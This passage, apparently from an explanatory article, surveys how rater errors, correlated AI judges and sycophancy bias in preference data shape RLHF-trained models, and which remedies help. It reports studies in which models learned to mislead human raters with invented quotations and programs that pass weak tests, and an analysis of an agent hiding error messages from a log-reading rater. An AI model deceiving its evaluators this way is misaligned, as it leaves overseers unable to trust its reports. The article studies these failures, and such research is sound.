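The last column follows from *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which gives an upper limit on how far a trained model falls short of the best one. For a flip rate ε below one half, this limit grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so keeping it fixed takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with no flips. If the flip rate is above 50%, more data makes the model more strongly favor the wrong order.

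A quarter may be a realistic error rate for human raters. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and raters agreed on 63% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Two people who each independently mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons would agree on 62.5% of them. This estimate assumes that every disagreement is an error, which is doubtful.

Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in that dataset and trained reward models on the results. Swapping 10% lowered a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. A developer who checks only the rankings could easily miss the smaller gap.

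The effect of errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model's preference flipped on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the labels on the clearest 30% were reversed. People probably make most of their errors on close pairs, so a test that reverses a random 30% of labels understates their effect.

### Finding the reliable raters

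If several people label each pair, developers can give more weight to the better raters. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to do this without an answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of bored, confused and engaged viewers, gives the steps:

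1. Guess the right label for each item from everyone's labels.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate, treating the guesses as correct.
3. Guess the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose Dora agrees with Eli 58% of the time and with Finn equally often, while Eli and Finn agree with each other 52% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three do better than chance, Dora must be 90% accurate and the other two 60% accurate. When Dora picks A and the other two pick B, a majority vote chooses B even though A has an 80% chance of being right. The probability of these picks is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is right, so A is four times as likely.

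This method only works if, once the right answer is known, one rater's label doesn't help predict another's. If Eli and Finn believe the same baking myths, they will often agree, and the method will rate them as reliable and Dora, who knows better, as unreliable.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

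k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid–Skene and similar methods closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the right answers.

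*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Kohli's figures may even be too favorable, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so an error that most of them shared would count as correct.

### Raters who like to hear agreement

One error raters may share is a liking for sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.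 Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also did worse on harder misconceptions, although the raters were not the users who held the misconceptions.

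More recent evidence suggests that the bias in ratings is smaller and less uniform than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. They compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and with Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

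| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the users were right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a concern, but Community Alignment suggests that such a bias is not inevitable. The datasets differ in their raters, topics and instructions, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference in results.

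Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, with no further training. Replacing human raters does not necessarily help. In a small model, training with an AI judge produced about three points more inappropriate agreement when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

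### Raters who can't see the whole picture

Raters can also make the same mistake because they all lack the same information. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after RLHF, but the output was barely more accurate. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted wrong answers more often after training. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

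The wrong answers had become more convincing. Some included invented quotations, and some faulty programs passed all the simple tests people wrote for them.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious flaws in this experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model did not see the stories at all. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it learned to give answers that sounded correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of the problem reported in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

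Wen and colleagues replied that limiting raters' information is realistic, since a hurried rater won't read a long story either. That is a fair point about some ratings, but the experiment shows only that models can become misleading when nothing in the reward depends on the truth. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide any error messages, while the rater sees only a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible error is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden failure −10, and no attempt at all 0. If an empty log makes the rater think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the rater will value it at −1. Hiding the error then scores better than showing it, although the outcome is worse for the rater. Showing the error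 scores better only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

Suspicious raters can also lead an agent to fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that when training selects an inferior way of behaving because raters have only partial information, the agent must be making its work look better than it is, sacrificing too much to show that its work is good, or both. Adding more raters would not help if they all read the same log.

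### Disagreement that isn't error

A label that differs from the majority may reflect a different preference rather than a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives.

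Suppose three answers give the right amount of salt. One is plain, one adds a joke and one adds a health warning. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them plain, joke, warning, and the other 40% rank them warning, plain, joke. The plain answer beats the joke every time and the warning 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 80%. The warning averages 40% and the joke 30%. Ranking the answers by average win rate therefore gives plain, warning, joke. No rater gave that order, and it puts the warning above the joke although 60% of raters prefer the joke.

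Comparisons can also hide how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly well-off students that users would rather not hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If mentioning the grants is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need them and −1 to everyone else, the average value is +1.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning them. The Dawid–Skene method could make this worse, because it might class the low-income students as unreliable raters.

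Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled ranking will normally match the ranking by average value if each person's judgement is the average value plus independent random noise, and the noise is distributed the same way for every answer. In general, however, no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone.

Weak preferences and real disagreement are hard to tell apart. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and 91% of the time they did not report the switch. Many of their original choices can't have been strongly held, though they were not necessarily wrong.

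### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Suppose that raters prefer the answer that goes along with two cups of salt 55% of the time. A model that imitated their choices would go along with the user 55% of the time. A reward model would give that answer a score 0.2 higher than the correction, and RLHF would then push the chatbot towards the higher score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

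new probability ∝ original probability × exp(s × reward)

The variable s is the weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty for changing the model. If the chatbot was originally equally likely to give either answer, it will go along with the user 55% of the time when s is 1, 73% when s is 5, 88% when s is 10 and 98% when s is 20. Raising s has the same effect here as lowering the temperature.

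Optimisation also strengthens good preferences. In the random case, where the better answer won 65% of the comparisons, the chatbot would give that answer 96% of the time when s is 5. Strong optimisation can therefore make up for the smaller margin that random errors leave, but it also turns a slight bias shared by the raters into a large bias in the chatbot's answers.

The result also depends on the original model. If it agreed with the user only 1% of the time, it would still do so only 7% of the time with an s of 10. With strong optimisation, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can also outweigh the average, so agreement may increase even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

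Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

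Selecting for a high score also favours answers that the reward model overrates by accident. In Wu's experiment, one reward model was trained with half its labels swapped. As the number of candidates rose to 64, it gave the answers it chose higher and higher scores, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated those answers no better than random picks. With nothing else to learn, the first model had learned to score longer answers higher.

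### Which remedies remove which errors?

**Noise-tolerant losses** are for random errors. The version that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose changes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

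With a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss on the recorded label minus half the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on the true labels, so it restores the full margin. It can't restore the information lost to the flips, so training still needs more data than it would with clean labels.

The correction also makes a shared bias worse. If raters favour agreement 55% of the time and the developer assumes 25% random flips, the formula gives a true preference of 60%. Systematic errors that depend on the order of the two answers are easier to deal with. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that these errors become ordinary random flips if the software shuffles the order.

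**Modelling the raters** can correct a shared error if the model of the raters is right. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's limited view into the reward calculation, their simulated agent found the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard training had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. To do this, they had to know exactly what the rater believed on seeing an empty log. Even then, some reward functions that would encourage hiding errors fitted the ratings perfectly. This ambiguity is a milder form of the impossibility result for inferring preferences.

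Siththaranjan and colleagues account for disagreement by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method suits answers that some people consider dangerous. It is less clear that it would help in the Pell Grant example, where most students prefer an answer that doesn't mention the grant.

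Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the salt example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the bias. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible, but they have not tested it. Applying the penalty also requires a system that can tell when the chatbot is agreeing with a mistaken user, which is much of what the raters were supposed to judge.

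**Helping raters check answers** addresses mistakes they make because they lack time or knowledge. Wen and colleagues list several ways for AI to help, including splitting up a task, writing test cases, criticising an answer and having two models debate it. Few studies had tried these on subtle, misleading errors. The corrected story experiment is encouraging because its gains came largely from giving the full stories to both the model and the reward model, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the reward model seeing them. For some mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a proof checker or a set of tests, though weak tests miss some errors. None of these methods would change the ratings of the Pell Grant advice, because the students who voted against it had not made a mistake.
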